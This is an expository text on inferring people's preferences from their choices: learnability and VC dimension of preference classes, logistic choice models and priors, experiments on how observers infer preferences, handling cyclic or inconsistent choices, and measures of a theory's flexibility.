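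Chambers and colleagues prove that the estimator converges in probability to the true ranking. They again assume a well-behaved space and a closed class of locally strict rankings. The pairs must also come from independent random draws that can land anywhere in the space, and ties must have probability zero. Alice needn't know how often Bob errs, and his error rate can vary from pair to pair. Closedness matters because, in many common spaces, any finite set of choices, errors included, fits some locally strict ranking perfectly.

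The probability of error must stay below one half for every kind of pair, except for a set of pairs with probability zero. If Bob usually picks the worse of two alternatives when it comes in a nicer box, the estimator will count the box as part of his preferences.

### How many choices

The number of choices Alice needs depends on how easily a wrong ranking can pass for the right one. In the example with Nora, the truth fits a random choice 6 percentage points more often than the rival does. Let r(η) be the smallest such gap between a true ranking and any candidate that lies at least a distance η from it. If the class is not too flexible, in a sense defined below, the number of choices that brings the estimate within η of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ is

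N(η, δ) = O( ln(1/δ) / r(η)² ),

where O means that N grows no faster than this expression, up to a constant factor. Halving r(η) quadruples the bound, whereas greater certainty is cheap because δ enters only through a logarithm.

The constant is large. Chambers and colleagues give it in their proof, and for a class as simple as Nora's lemonade rankings, with r(η) = 0.06 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 20 million choices. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a host with twenty choices. Nobody would need 20 million in practice. The bound is that high because it has to cover the worst case and the steps of the proof are loose.

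The gap r(η) can also shrink very quickly as η shrinks. For lotteries over d prizes, with error rates that stay a fixed margin below one half, the bound on the number of choices grows like 1/η^(8(d−1)). With three prizes, Alice needs up to 65,536 times as many choices to halve the distance η.

### Measuring flexibility

The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is a precise measure of how flexible a class of rankings is. A class *shatters* a set of questions if, for every possible pattern of answers, some ranking in the class fits. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters, or infinite if there is no largest.

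In the lemonade rankings, Nora prefers whichever glass is closer to her ideal. Either answer to a single question fits some ideal, so the class shatters one question. It can't shatter two. If one pair has its midpoint at 2 and another at 4, Nora can't choose the less sweet glass from the first pair and the sweeter glass from the second, because her ideal would have to be both below 2 and above 4. If the midpoints are equal, the two answers have to match. The VC dimension is therefore 1.

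Now suppose only that Nora likes her lemonade less the further it gets from her ideal in either direction, though her liking may fall faster on one side than on the other. If her ideal is 3, the pairs (2.5, 3.5), (2, 4), (1.5, 4.5) and (1, 5) are nested, and in each pair she might prefer either glass, whatever she prefers in the others. The class of such preferences therefore shatters these four questions. We could add as many nested pairs as we like, so its VC dimension is infinite. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) gives these single-peaked preferences as an example of a class with finite VC dimension, but the nested pairs show that the dimension is finite only under some further restriction, such as symmetry.

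Basu and Echenique explain VC dimension with the example of a theorist who wants to publish and an editor who doesn't trust her. She designs her own questionnaire, and the results fit her theory. If the number of questions is no larger than the theory's VC dimension, she could have chosen questions for which no set of answers would contradict the theory. With one more question than that, at least one pattern of answers would have refuted it, whichever questions she chose.

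### Probably approximately correct

The VC dimension also shows how many choices one needs for prediction. In *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, an analyst sees a person's answers to random questions and predicts the answers to new ones from the same source. "Approximately correct" means that she gets at most a share ε of the new answers wrong. "Probably" means that she achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unlucky sample can always mislead her. A class is *learnable* if some method can meet any such target with a finite number of questions that works for every ranking in the class and every way of drawing the questions.

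A class of rankings is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. (This is a general theorem of learning theory, apart from a technical condition, and Basu and Echenique apply it to preferences.) When the person makes no mistakes, the number of questions is of the order of

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For Nora's ideal amount of sugar, with ε and δ both at 0.05, this is (1 + 3)/0.05, or about 80, times a constant.

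Even when the VC dimension is infinite, the estimator that contradicts the fewest observed choices converges to the true ranking if the class is closed and the other conditions hold. But the analyst can't fix in advance a number of choices that would make her predictions reliable for every possible ranking and every distribution of questions.

### Which preferences are learnable

Beigman and Vohra's *Learning from revealed preference* (2006) showed that the class of all increasing and concave utility functions is not learnable from purchases, even for a shopper who never makes a mistake. By Afriat's theorem, some function in this class fits any consistent set of purchases, so an analyst can always explain such a shopper's past purchases and still have no guarantee about her next one.

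Beigman and Vohra also found a condition that makes learning possible. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) restates it as a requirement that what a person buys change by no more than a fixed multiple of any change in income. The number of purchases required then grows only as a power of 1/ε and 1/δ. Gauthier and colleagues use this to test whether someone's preferences have a given property, such as homotheticity. They fit a demand function to the purchases and work out how far the true one could be from it. If the fitted function violates the property by more than that distance could explain, they reject the property, with a small, known risk of error.

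Narrower classes of utility functions can be learned from far fewer purchases. Zadimoghaddam and Roth considered linear utility, where each scoop of a good is always worth the same. Suppose the shop has one scoop each of tea and cocoa left, at 3 coins and 1 coin. Nora has 3.5 coins and buys all the tea and half the cocoa. Under linear utility, she first buys the good that gives her more value per coin, so a scoop of tea must be worth at least three times as much to her as a scoop of cocoa. Their method collects such bounds for every pair of goods until it can predict almost all future purchases. With n goods, it needs on the order of n² ln(n²/δ)/δ purchases, where δ is both the error rate and the chance of failure.

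Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, reduced this to the order of d/ε for d goods and an error rate of ε, and showed that no method can do substantially better. With ten goods and an error rate of 5 per cent, d/ε is 200. For goods that a person uses only in fixed proportions, such as two spoonfuls of sugar to every cup, their bound is a constant, which makes sense because a single purchase shows the proportions.

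Basu and Echenique compare three theories of choice between bets whose payoffs depend on which of several *states* of the world turns out to be true. In *expected utility*, a person gives each state a probability and ranks bets by their average payoff. But many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in ways that no assignment of probabilities to states can explain. The other two theories allow for this. *Choquet expected utility* gives a weight to every set of states, and these weights needn't add up as probabilities do. In *max–min expected utility*, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the set that gives it the lowest average payoff.

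| States | VC dimension, expected utility | VC dimension, Choquet | VC dimension, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | At least 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | At least 252 | Infinite |
| 20 | 20 | At least 184,756 | Infinite |

These figures assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and would be higher otherwise. Max–min expected utility is not learnable with three or more states, but becomes learnable if the analyst limits how complex the person's set of probabilities can be. Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute for finding the VC dimension, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

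For choices between streams of payments over T periods, *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) finds a VC dimension between T − 1 and T + 1 if a person can discount each period by any amount. For more specific models of discounting, the dimension grows only with the logarithm of T.

A class can be learnable in this sense even if nobody knows a fast way to find the best-fitting member. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) warns of this for rules that combine several people's utilities into one score. The VC dimension of these rules is finite, but the error can have many low points, and a search can get stuck in one that isn't the lowest.

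### From rankings to utilities

Even if the inferred rankings converge to the right one, the utility numbers may not. Nora's utilities were 1 for cocoa, 0.7 for tea and 0 for coffee. If the host divides them by any positive k and adds 1, the new numbers represent the same ranking of drinks and lotteries. At k = 100 they are 1.01, 1.007 and 1, and as k grows they all approach 1, which would represent indifference among the three drinks. *Recovering Utility*, by Chambers and colleagues, gives a similar example where a common way of standardising the numbers doesn't prevent this.

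If the alternatives are money lotteries and more money is never worse, the analyst can ensure that utilities converge whenever the rankings do by setting the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and the largest at 1. This result holds for expected utility and many of its generalisations, and it extends to the person's beliefs about the states of the world.

For bundles, Chambers and colleagues use a scale that works like a certainty equivalent. If Nora likes (4, 1) exactly as much as (2.5, 2.5), its utility is 2.5. They assume that a person makes mistakes but picks the better alternative with a probability at least a fixed margin above one half. With a known limit on how steeply utility can change and a class of finite VC dimension, their bound on the error in the utilities shrinks like n^(−1/(2d)) for n choices and d goods. With two goods, the host needs 16 times as many choices to halve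 the bound. If he assumes homothetic preferences instead of a limit on steepness, he needs 256 times as many.

### Rare questions and unsampled regions

Like out-of-sample tests, PAC guarantees cover only new questions from the same source as the old ones. They also average over that source, so they allow any amount of error on questions that rarely come up. Suppose 99 in 100 of the host's questions are about glasses with one to five spoonfuls of sugar, and the other is about glasses with seven or more. A ranking that is wrong about every very sweet glass and right about the rest errs on only 1 in 100 questions, so it still meets a 5 per cent error target.

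If very sweet glasses never come up, the questions are no longer dense, so the convergence theorem doesn't apply to those glasses. In a broad class of rankings, you can infer little about a person's preferences in one region from her preferences in another.

Chambers and colleagues point out that under a theory as strong as expected utility, questions about a small region of lotteries are enough to determine the ranking of all of them. The host could ask Nora only about lotteries that give each of three drinks a probability between 30 and 40 per cent and, with enough choices, still work out how she ranks a 5 per cent chance of cocoa. But suppose she follows the theory in that region and treats any chance below 10 per cent as twice as large as it is. Then all the choices he observes fit the theory and his estimates converge, but he values a 5 per cent chance of cocoa at half what it is worth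 to her.

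## Fitting noisy and inconsistent choices

When the host looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of Nora's choices, he treats all her mistakes alike. But she is surely more likely to pick the drink she likes less when she likes both almost equally than when she can't stand one of them. If he builds this into his choice model, he can estimate how much more she likes tea than coffee from how often she picks tea over coffee.

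### Utility plus random error

Suppose a drink's appeal at any moment is its utility plus a random error, and Nora takes whichever drink appeals to her most. The error covers passing moods, inattention and anything else the host can't see. She takes tea over coffee if

u(tea) + ε₁ > u(coffee) + ε₂.

How often this happens depends on the utility gap g = u(tea) − u(coffee) and on the distribution of the errors. The most convenient assumption is that they are independent and follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve in which an error falls below any value ε with probability exp(−e^(−ε)). For a given ε₁, Nora takes tea if ε₂ is below g + ε₁. Averaging over all values of ε₁, and writing s for e^(−ε₁), gives

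P(tea) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) · exp(−s·e^(−g)) ds = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

This is the *logistic choice model*. A gap of 0 gives tea a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives it 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives it 0.95. The probability of tea equals e^u(tea) divided by the sum of e^u(tea) and e^u(coffee). Statisticians call this form the *Bradley–Terry model*. It extends to longer menus, where each drink's probability is its e^u divided by the sum of e^u for all the drinks on the menu.

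The size of the errors now sets the unit of utility, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order. This depends on people making more mistakes when the stakes are smaller. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, point out that hardly anyone would choose between 10 and 20 dollars at random in proportion to their utilities. If a person takes the 20 dollars every time, the logistic model can match that only with an infinite utility gap, which is implausible for a difference of 10 dollars.

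Independent errors cause a different problem, which Jern and colleagues illustrate with a classic example. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The commuter should still drive half the time, but the logistic model predicts a third. An analyst who uses the model to infer preferences will also treat a decision to drive as stronger evidence of a preference for the car than it is, because the model counts the buses as two separate alternatives. The *probit model* uses normally distributed errors, which can be correlated, so it can treat the two buses as near-duplicates. Its probabilities have no simple formula, so analysts usually have to approximate them by simulation.

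### Three times out of three

The *likelihood* of a set of utilities is the probability that the choice model assigns to the observed choices if those utilities are correct. For independent choices between pairs, it is the product of

1 / (1 + e^(−(utility of the chosen alternative − utility of the rejected one)))

over all the choices. The standard method is to pick the utilities that make this product as large as possible.

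Suppose Nora has chosen tea over coffee three times out of three. The likelihood for a gap of g is then 1/(1 + e^(−g))³, which is 0.125 for a gap of 0, 0.39 for a gap of 1, 0.86 for a gap of 3 and 0.9999 for a gap of 10. It has no peak because it keeps rising as the gap grows. A host who keeps increasing the gap to raise the likelihood will conclude that Nora would never choose coffee, even though someone choosing by the flip of a fair coin would pick tea all three times with probability 1/8.

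The same thing happens whenever a strict ranking fits all the choices, because moving its utilities further apart brings the predicted probability of every observed choice closer to 1. For choices between pairs, the likelihood has a finite peak only if a chain of choices, each going from winner to loser, leads from every alternative to every other. A chain from tea to coffee and another from coffee back to tea contradict each other. The method therefore gives a finite answer only when a person's choices contain contradictions, and a few scattered choices often contain none.

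The usual remedy is a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the host thinks about the gap before he sees any choices. Suppose he uses a standard normal distribution, which is centred on 0 and puts about two thirds of its probability between −1 and 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and the product is highest where

−3 ln(1 + e^(−g)) − g²/2

is highest. Setting the slope to zero gives 3/(1 + e^g) = g, so the best estimate is about 0.88. With that gap, the model predicts tea with probability 0.71. The term g²/2 acts like the penalty on the coefficients of the lemonade polynomial.

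If Nora chose tea thirty times out of thirty, the estimate would rise to 2.43 and the prediction to 0.92. The host could get almost the same result from the original three choices by tripling the width of his prior, which gives 2.35 and 0.91. With so few choices, the estimate depends heavily on the width of the prior, and those choices don't show which width is right.

### What a prior can supply

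A prior on a single utility gap only keeps the estimate from being extreme, but a joint prior on many utilities can also specify which ones tend to be similar, so that choices about one alternative inform the estimates for others.

One way to do this is to assume smoothness. A *Gaussian process* is a prior over whole functions in which the utilities at any set of points have a joint normal distribution, usually with a high correlation between nearby points. Suppose the correlation between the utilities of two glasses of lemonade that differ by d spoonfuls of sugar is exp(−d²/2). Nora chooses the glass with three spoonfuls over the glass with one all three times, and the host scales the prior so that the gap between their utilities has the standard normal distribution, as before. He again estimates this gap at 0.88. He also estimates that she prefers three and a half spoonfuls to one by 0.87,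 although nobody has offered her a glass with three and a half. For seven spoonfuls against eight, he estimates a gap of practically zero, because those amounts are too far from the data for her choices to change his prior much.

Options can also share features. In *A rational model of preference learning and choice prediction by children*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues use a standard econometric model in which an option's utility is the sum of the utilities of its features. If the features are "hot" and "sweet", Nora's choice of tea over lemonade is also evidence about how much she likes coffee, because coffee is hot too. The host also has fewer numbers to estimate. Adding utilities fails when features interact. Jern and colleagues observe that chips and salsa may taste better together than either does alone, while ice cream and tomatoes taste worse.

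The third source of information is other people. Suppose the host has served many guests, and their gaps between tea and coffee average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so most of them prefer coffee. If he uses this distribution as his prior for Nora, her three choices of tea raise his estimate of her gap only to 0.29, and he predicts tea with probability 0.57. If the guests had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5, his estimate would be −0.53, and he would expect her to choose coffee next time even though she had chosen tea every time. Relying on other guests in this way is sensible if Nora's tastes are typical, but it can misjudge her if they are unusual.

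A *hierarchical model* uses everyone's choices to estimate the population's average and spread together with each person's utilities. In one common version, which Lucas and colleagues describe, individual utilities are normally distributed around a population mean, which has its own normal prior. A *mixed logit model* averages the logistic probabilities over the population's distribution, so it can predict the choices of someone with no observed choices. It can approximate almost any population of utility maximisers if the analyst chooses a suitable distribution.

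### How people read each other's choices

Ordinary observers face the same problem as the host, and psychologists have compared these observers' inferences with those of the logistic model. Jern and colleagues call the approach *inverse decision-making* because it starts with a model of how preferences produce choices and uses Bayes's rule to infer the preferences from the choices. In their simplest example, someone chooses a bag containing candy X over two other bags, one containing candy A and the other candy B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to this person, with prior probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. After the choice, the probability that X is worth 2 rises from 40 to 56 per cent. The probability would have stayed at 40 per cent if X had been in every bag.

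In the main experiment, 85 students each received 47 cards. Each card showed the options offered to an imaginary person and the one that person picked, which always included X. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The items were candies for about half the students. For the rest, they were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and the students judged how well the person tolerated X instead. The model added up the utilities of the items in each option and used a normal prior, with no parameters fitted to the students' answers. The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the students' average ordering was 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, where 1 means identical orderings.

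Replacing the Gumbel errors with normal ones made almost no difference, so the experiment can't show which kind of error people assume. The correlation fell to −0.51 when Jern and colleagues left out part of Bayes's rule and ordered the candy cards only by how probable each choice would be for someone whose favourite was X. That shortcut gives the highest score to someone who took the only bag offered, although they would have taken it whatever was in it.

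They also tested a rival model that does not use preferences and instead predicts the students' orderings from up to ten surface features of a choice, such as the number of items in the chosen bag. They fitted it to 37 of the cards, used five more to select the features, and tested it on the last five, repeating this for 500 random splits. Its average correlation on the test cards was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, well below the unfitted inverse model's 0.98 and 0.90. Overfitting caused much of this shortfall. A regularised version reached 0.85 for candies and 0.88 for shocks, close to the inverse model for shocks.

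The average for shocks also hides differences between the students. *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier report on the same data by Jern, Lucas and Kemp, sorted 29 of the students who judged shocks into four groups. The inverse model was the best fit for the 20 students in the two larger groups, but simple rules based on one or two features fitted the other nine better.

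A later experiment tested whether observers allow for error. If people never made mistakes, seeing someone choose X over A a second time would add no information. Thirty online participants compared eight pairs of records of choices, including some that differed only in how often the person had made the same choice. In all eight comparisons, their judgments matched the logistic model's predictions, and they treated repeated choices of X as stronger evidence that the person liked it.

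Children seem to make similar inferences. Lucas and colleagues applied their model to a study in which a puppet called Squirrel took five red discs from a box of 38 toys. Three- and four-year-olds then had two chances to give Squirrel the toy he liked, each time from three kinds. When every toy in the box was a red disc, they picked the disc an average of 0.96 times out of two. When half the toys were discs, the average was 1.29, and when only 18 per cent were, it was 1.67. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, though this covers only three boxes. The model did not predict that the children would favour the disc even when Squirrel had no other toy to take. Adding to the model an unseen alternative that Squirrel might have preferred raised the correlation to 0.95.

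*Learning Structured Preferences* concerns goods that affect each other's value. In one of its scenarios, John chooses a holiday with three days on the beach and four on a cruise over one with four on the beach and two on a cruise. He must then choose between five days of each and eight on the beach with two on a cruise. Let α be a weight between 0 and 1. If beach days (b) and cruise days (c) are substitutes, his utility is αb + (1 − α)c. His first choice implies that α is below 2/3, but he should take the eight beach days if α is above 1/2, so the first choice doesn't settle the second. If the two are complements, his utility is the smaller of αb and (1 − α)c. The first choice then implies that α is above 2/5, and five days of each is better for every such α, so the second choice is settled.

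The experiment used eleven scenarios, each with sixteen sets of quantities, and 480 online participants. A third formula, Cobb–Douglas, covered goods that work best in a certain ratio but have some value in any ratio. Participants' answers best matched the substitutes formula in all four scenarios about substitutes, and the complements formula in three of the four about complements. But in two of the three Cobb–Douglas scenarios, the substitutes formula fitted better than the Cobb–Douglas formula. Two crude rules did about as well as the formulas: choosing the bundle with more of the favourite good for substitutes, and keeping to the ratio chosen last time for complements. The formulas were better mainly at predicting how strongly people favoured one bundle over the other.

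All these studies compare observers' inferences with a model's. The choosers were imaginary people or a puppet, so there were no real preferences to check either set of inferences against. The results support the logistic model as an account of how people infer preferences from choices, but they don't show how accurate those inferences are.

### Going round in circles

Suppose Nora chooses vanilla ice cream over chocolate, chocolate over mint, and mint over vanilla. No ranking fits all three choices. Picking the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices doesn't identify her favourite flavour, because three rankings contradict only one choice each, and each puts a different flavour first.

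Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, take another route. They treat each comparison as a number, the degree to which one alternative beats the other, and look for scores whose differences come as close as possible to these numbers in the least-squares sense. If each of Nora's three choices counts as a win by 1, the scores should satisfy

s(vanilla) − s(chocolate) = 1,

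s(chocolate) − s(mint) = 1,

s(mint) − s(vanilla) = 1.

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 3, so this is impossible. The squared errors are smallest when all three scores are equal.

In general, the method splits the comparisons into a part that comes from scores and a part that is purely cyclic, a split called the *Hodge decomposition*. Suppose Nora faces each pair many times, and the host measures each win by the logarithm of the odds, which is the utility gap in the logistic model. She takes vanilla over chocolate 95 per cent of the time, chocolate over mint 88 per cent, and mint over vanilla 73 per cent, so the wins measure about 3, 2 and 1. Their sum around the cycle, 6, is called the *curl*. Subtracting a third of the curl, 2, from each comparison leaves 1, 0 and −1. Vanilla therefore scores 1 more than chocolate and mint, which tie.

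| Comparison | Observed win | From scores | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla over chocolate | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chocolate over mint | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mint over vanilla | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The two parts are at right angles, so their sums of squares add up to the total. Here the scores account for only 2 out of 14, so the host should put little trust in them. Jiang and colleagues call this measure a certificate of reliability for the ranking. Finding the scores takes only a linear regression, whereas no fast method is known for finding the ranking with the fewest reversals among many alternatives.

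The circular part has two components. Curl is inconsistency around triangles. *Harmonic* inconsistency occurs around longer loops that contain no complete triangle, which may exist if some pairs have never been compared. When most of the inconsistency is curl, a ranking can be reliable on a large scale but unreliable in its details. Jiang and colleagues imagine a crowd of gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

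If Nora's choices form a single cycle, the logistic model also gives the three flavours equal utility, because the likelihood is highest when both options in each choice are equally probable. In a small informal test, a neural network trained with this likelihood ranked a list of items correctly even when 10 per cent of the choices were random. When the training choices contained a cycle, the network still assigned roughly the right utilities, but it gave items near the cycle similar values. A table with one utility per item would have been enough for such a short list. A network becomes useful when it can use similarities between items to predict choices about new ones.

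Whether giving the flavours equal scores is an improvement depends on why Nora's choices formed a cycle. If she hardly cares and chose at random, equal scores describe her well, and any strict ranking would be arbitrary. If she would make the same three choices tomorrow, each of the three strict rankings would predict two of them correctly, while equal scores would predict no better than chance. A stable cycle needn't involve a mistake, since one person can produce cycles by judging alternatives on several criteria, as Jiang and colleagues note. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, treats inconsistent choices as imperfect attempts to satisfy a small number of different preferences. She shows that an analyst can recover how many there are by keeping both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices low.

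### An inconsistent person or a wrong formula

For purchases, we can measure inconsistency in money. In the version of Nora's shopping that broke GARP, she twice spent 9 coins on a bundle when the other bundle would have cost 6. *Afriat's efficiency index* relaxes the test by a factor e between 0 and 1. A purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what she spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. For Nora it is 6/9, or about 0.67, which economists often interpret to mean that she wasted up to a third of her money.

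Afriat's index shrinks every budget by the same factor, so one inconsistent purchase can determine the result for a long and otherwise consistent record. Varian's index lets the factor differ between purchases and combines the adjustments. Nora's choices become consistent if one of her two budgets shrinks by a third and the other stays the same, so the root mean square of the two adjustments is 0.24. The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of purchases that must be discarded to make the rest consistent, which is one for Nora.

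None of these indices assumes a formula for utility. An analyst who does assume one faces a further difficulty, because a poor fit can mean that the person is inconsistent or that the formula is wrong. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, found a way to separate the two. For each purchase, they calculate the least money that would have bought something equally good according to the formula, and compare it with what the person spent. The shortfalls, combined as in Varian's index, measure the misfit. They prove that if the analyst could use any continuous, locally non-satiated utility function (with one minor technical condition), the smallest possible misfit would be exactly Varian's index. Therefore,

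misfit of the formula = inconsistency of the person + cost of insisting on the formula.

Suppose the host assumes that each scoop of tea has a fixed value to Nora, and so does each scoop of cocoa. For the inconsistent purchases, the best-fitting version of this formula values a scoop of tea and a scoop of cocoa equally. Nora spent 9 coins on (4, 1), but under this formula 5 scoops of cocoa would have been worth as much to her and cost only 5 coins. She could therefore have saved 4/9 of what she spent. The fraction is the same for the other purchase, so the misfit is 0.44. Her inconsistency accounts for 0.24 of this, and the formula accounts for the rest. Her original purchases satisfied GARP, so their misfit of 0.17 comes entirely from the formula.

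Halevy and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment in which each subject made 50 choices between portfolios that paid out in one of two equally likely cases. Their formula had two parameters, one for the usual caution about risk and one for any extra weight on the better or worse outcome. The table gives rounded figures for two subjects alongside Nora's.

| Choices | Misfit | From inconsistency | From the formula |
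|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, consistent purchases | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Nora, inconsistent purchases | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Subject 320 | 0.132 | 0 | 0.132 |
| Subject 209 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.028 |

The formula describes Subject 209, who violated GARP 114 times, much better than it describes Subject 320, who never violated it. An analyst who discarded inconsistent subjects would have excluded the one the formula worked for.

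When there are few choices, the split attributes most slips to the formula. A slip counts as inconsistency only if it contradicts another purchase, which can't happen with one purchase and seldom happens with two or three. A low inconsistency figure is therefore much stronger evidence of consistency after 50 choices than after two.

The same measure of misfit can also be used to choose the parameters. Halevy and colleagues compared it with non-linear least squares, which minimises the distance between predicted and actual purchases. That distance can be misleading for someone like Omar, who likes to have a lot of one thing. At equal prices, six scoops of tea and six of cocoa are equally good to him, but they are far apart, so least squares would count a large error if it predicted one and he bought the other.

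They tested both methods on 203 new subjects. Each subject first chose portfolios from budgets, and a computer immediately fitted the formula in both ways. The subject then chose from pairs of portfolios that the two fits ranked in opposite orders. The money-based fit correctly predicted about 54 per cent of these choices, a modest advantage, since 50 per cent would mean the two fits did equally well. Among subjects whose estimated preferences were non-convex, as Omar's are, it predicted 62.5 per cent correctly. Both fits used the same formula and the same choices, so the difference came entirely from how each method measured error. Both methods also minimise a person's departures from the formula, which does not protect against errors that follow a pattern.

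## Weighing fit against flexibility

Fit alone is a bad way for the host to choose between several formulas. An extra parameter can't make a formula's best fit worse, because he can always set it to a value at which it has no effect. If he goes by fit, he will keep adding parameters until he is back at the polynomial that ran through all five lemonade ratings.

Suppose Nora chooses once from each pair of tea, coffee and cocoa. Her three choices have eight possible outcomes. Six fit the theory that she has some strict ranking of the drinks, and the other two are cycles. Only one fits the theory that she always takes the sweeter drink. Suppose her choices fit both theories, and her host had given each a 50 per cent chance of being true. He assumes that if a theory is false, all eight outcomes are equally likely. His confidence that she has a ranking should then rise only to 57 per cent, because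 her choices would probably have fitted a ranking even if she didn't have one. His confidence in the sweetness theory should rise to 89 per cent.

### Hits minus area

The economist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a score, *predictive success*:

predictive success = hit rate − area.

A theory's score is its hit rate, the share of observations it allows, minus its area, the share of all possible outcomes it allows. A theory therefore scores 0 if it allows every outcome (1 − 1) or none (0 − 0). Suppose 20 guests each make the three choices, 18 of them make choices that fit a ranking, and 8 always take the sweeter drink.

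| Theory | Area | Hit rate | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests have a strict ranking | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Guests take the sweeter drink | 0.125 | 0.40 | 0.275 |

The sweetness theory wins, although it is wrong about 12 of the 20 guests.

Selten argued for subtracting the area from the hit rate, rather than dividing by it, by comparing the kinds of theory each formula would favour, as Cueva (2026) recounts in the working paper *Theory as Data Compression*. Dividing favours a theory that names only the single most likely outcome. With subtraction, the best theory allows exactly those outcomes that are more likely than average.

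The area depends on which outcomes the analyst counts as possible. If the host excludes cycles as impossible, the ranking theory allows all six remaining records, so it can't score above 0.

The measure also doesn't account for near misses. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, give an example where each data set consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. One model requires the second number to be larger than the first. Another divides the square of possible pairs into a grid and allows every other cell. Both models have an area of one half, but the grid model comes very close to fitting every possible pair. The area also can't distinguish between formulas that predict exact amounts. With two parameters, a formula produces at most a thin surface of predictions for 50 lotteries, so every such formula has an area of zero, as Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing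 the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*.

### Fitting made-up data

Fudenberg and colleagues measure flexibility by fitting a model to random data. The analyst first decides which data sets count as possible, or *eligible*, and draws many of them at random. She fits the model to each one and compares the remaining error with that of a simple baseline:

restrictiveness = average error of the model's best fits ÷ average error of the baseline.

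If the model contains the baseline as a special case, restrictiveness lies between 0 (the model fits every eligible data set) and 1 (it does no better than the baseline). The model that requires the second number to be larger scores about 0.30 and the grid model about 0.02.

*Completeness* measures how well the model does on real data:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) ÷ (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

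The lowest achievable error isn't zero, because different people value the same lottery differently and a single prediction can't match them all.

Their main test case is *cumulative prospect theory*, which allows for people who misjudge probabilities. For a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller prize z otherwise, their version is

certainty equivalent = [w(p)x^α + (1 − w(p))z^α]^(1/α),

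w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

As before, α describes the person's attitude to risk. The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight, and γ and δ set its shape. With γ = 0.63 and δ = 1, a person treats a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as 80%. With γ = 1 and δ = 2.25, they treat a 10% chance as 20% and a 90% chance as about 95%. So γ controls how much the weights flatten out, and δ raises or lowers all of them.

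Fudenberg and colleagues compared this formula with *disappointment aversion*, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worth less to them than the lottery itself. The data were 179 people's valuations of 25 two-prize lotteries. The baseline prediction for each lottery was its average prize. In eligible data sets, every valuation had to lie between the two prizes and rise whenever either prize or the chance of the larger prize went up.

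| Theory | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |

Prospect theory's completeness of 95 per cent looks less impressive next to its restrictiveness of 0.28, which means that it also removes 72 per cent of the baseline's error on random data. It still fits real valuations better than random ones. Disappointment aversion fits real valuations worse, removing only 27 per cent of the baseline's error on them compared with 53 per cent on random data. It therefore excludes a lot of behaviour, including much of what people do.

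An early draft of the same paper (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) suggested combining the two measures by subtracting a model's relative error on real data from its relative error on random data. With the published figures, prospect theory gets 0.28 − 0.05 = 0.23 and disappointment aversion gets 0.47 − 0.73 = −0.26. The published version leaves the weighing to the analyst and excludes only models that some rival beats on both measures.

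Some parameters improve a model more than others. Adding γ to a version of prospect theory made it much more complete and only a little less restrictive, while adding δ made it only slightly more complete and much less restrictive. A version with γ alone was more complete and more restrictive than one with α and δ.

These scores depended little on what counted as possible here. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the requirement that better lotteries get higher valuations, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. The choice of lotteries mattered far more, with restrictiveness at 0.57 for a set of lotteries with three prizes and 0.83 for a set with six.

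### Counting parameters and holding data back

Two older criteria add a penalty for every parameter. If L is the highest likelihood a model can reach on the data, k its number of parameters and n the number of observations, then

Akaike information criterion (AIC) = −2 ln L + 2k,

Bayesian information criterion (BIC) = −2 ln L + k ln n.

The analyst picks the model with the lowest AIC or BIC. With 50 observations, each parameter adds a penalty of 2 under AIC and 3.9 under BIC. Both criteria measure flexibility by the number of parameters, regardless of what those parameters do.

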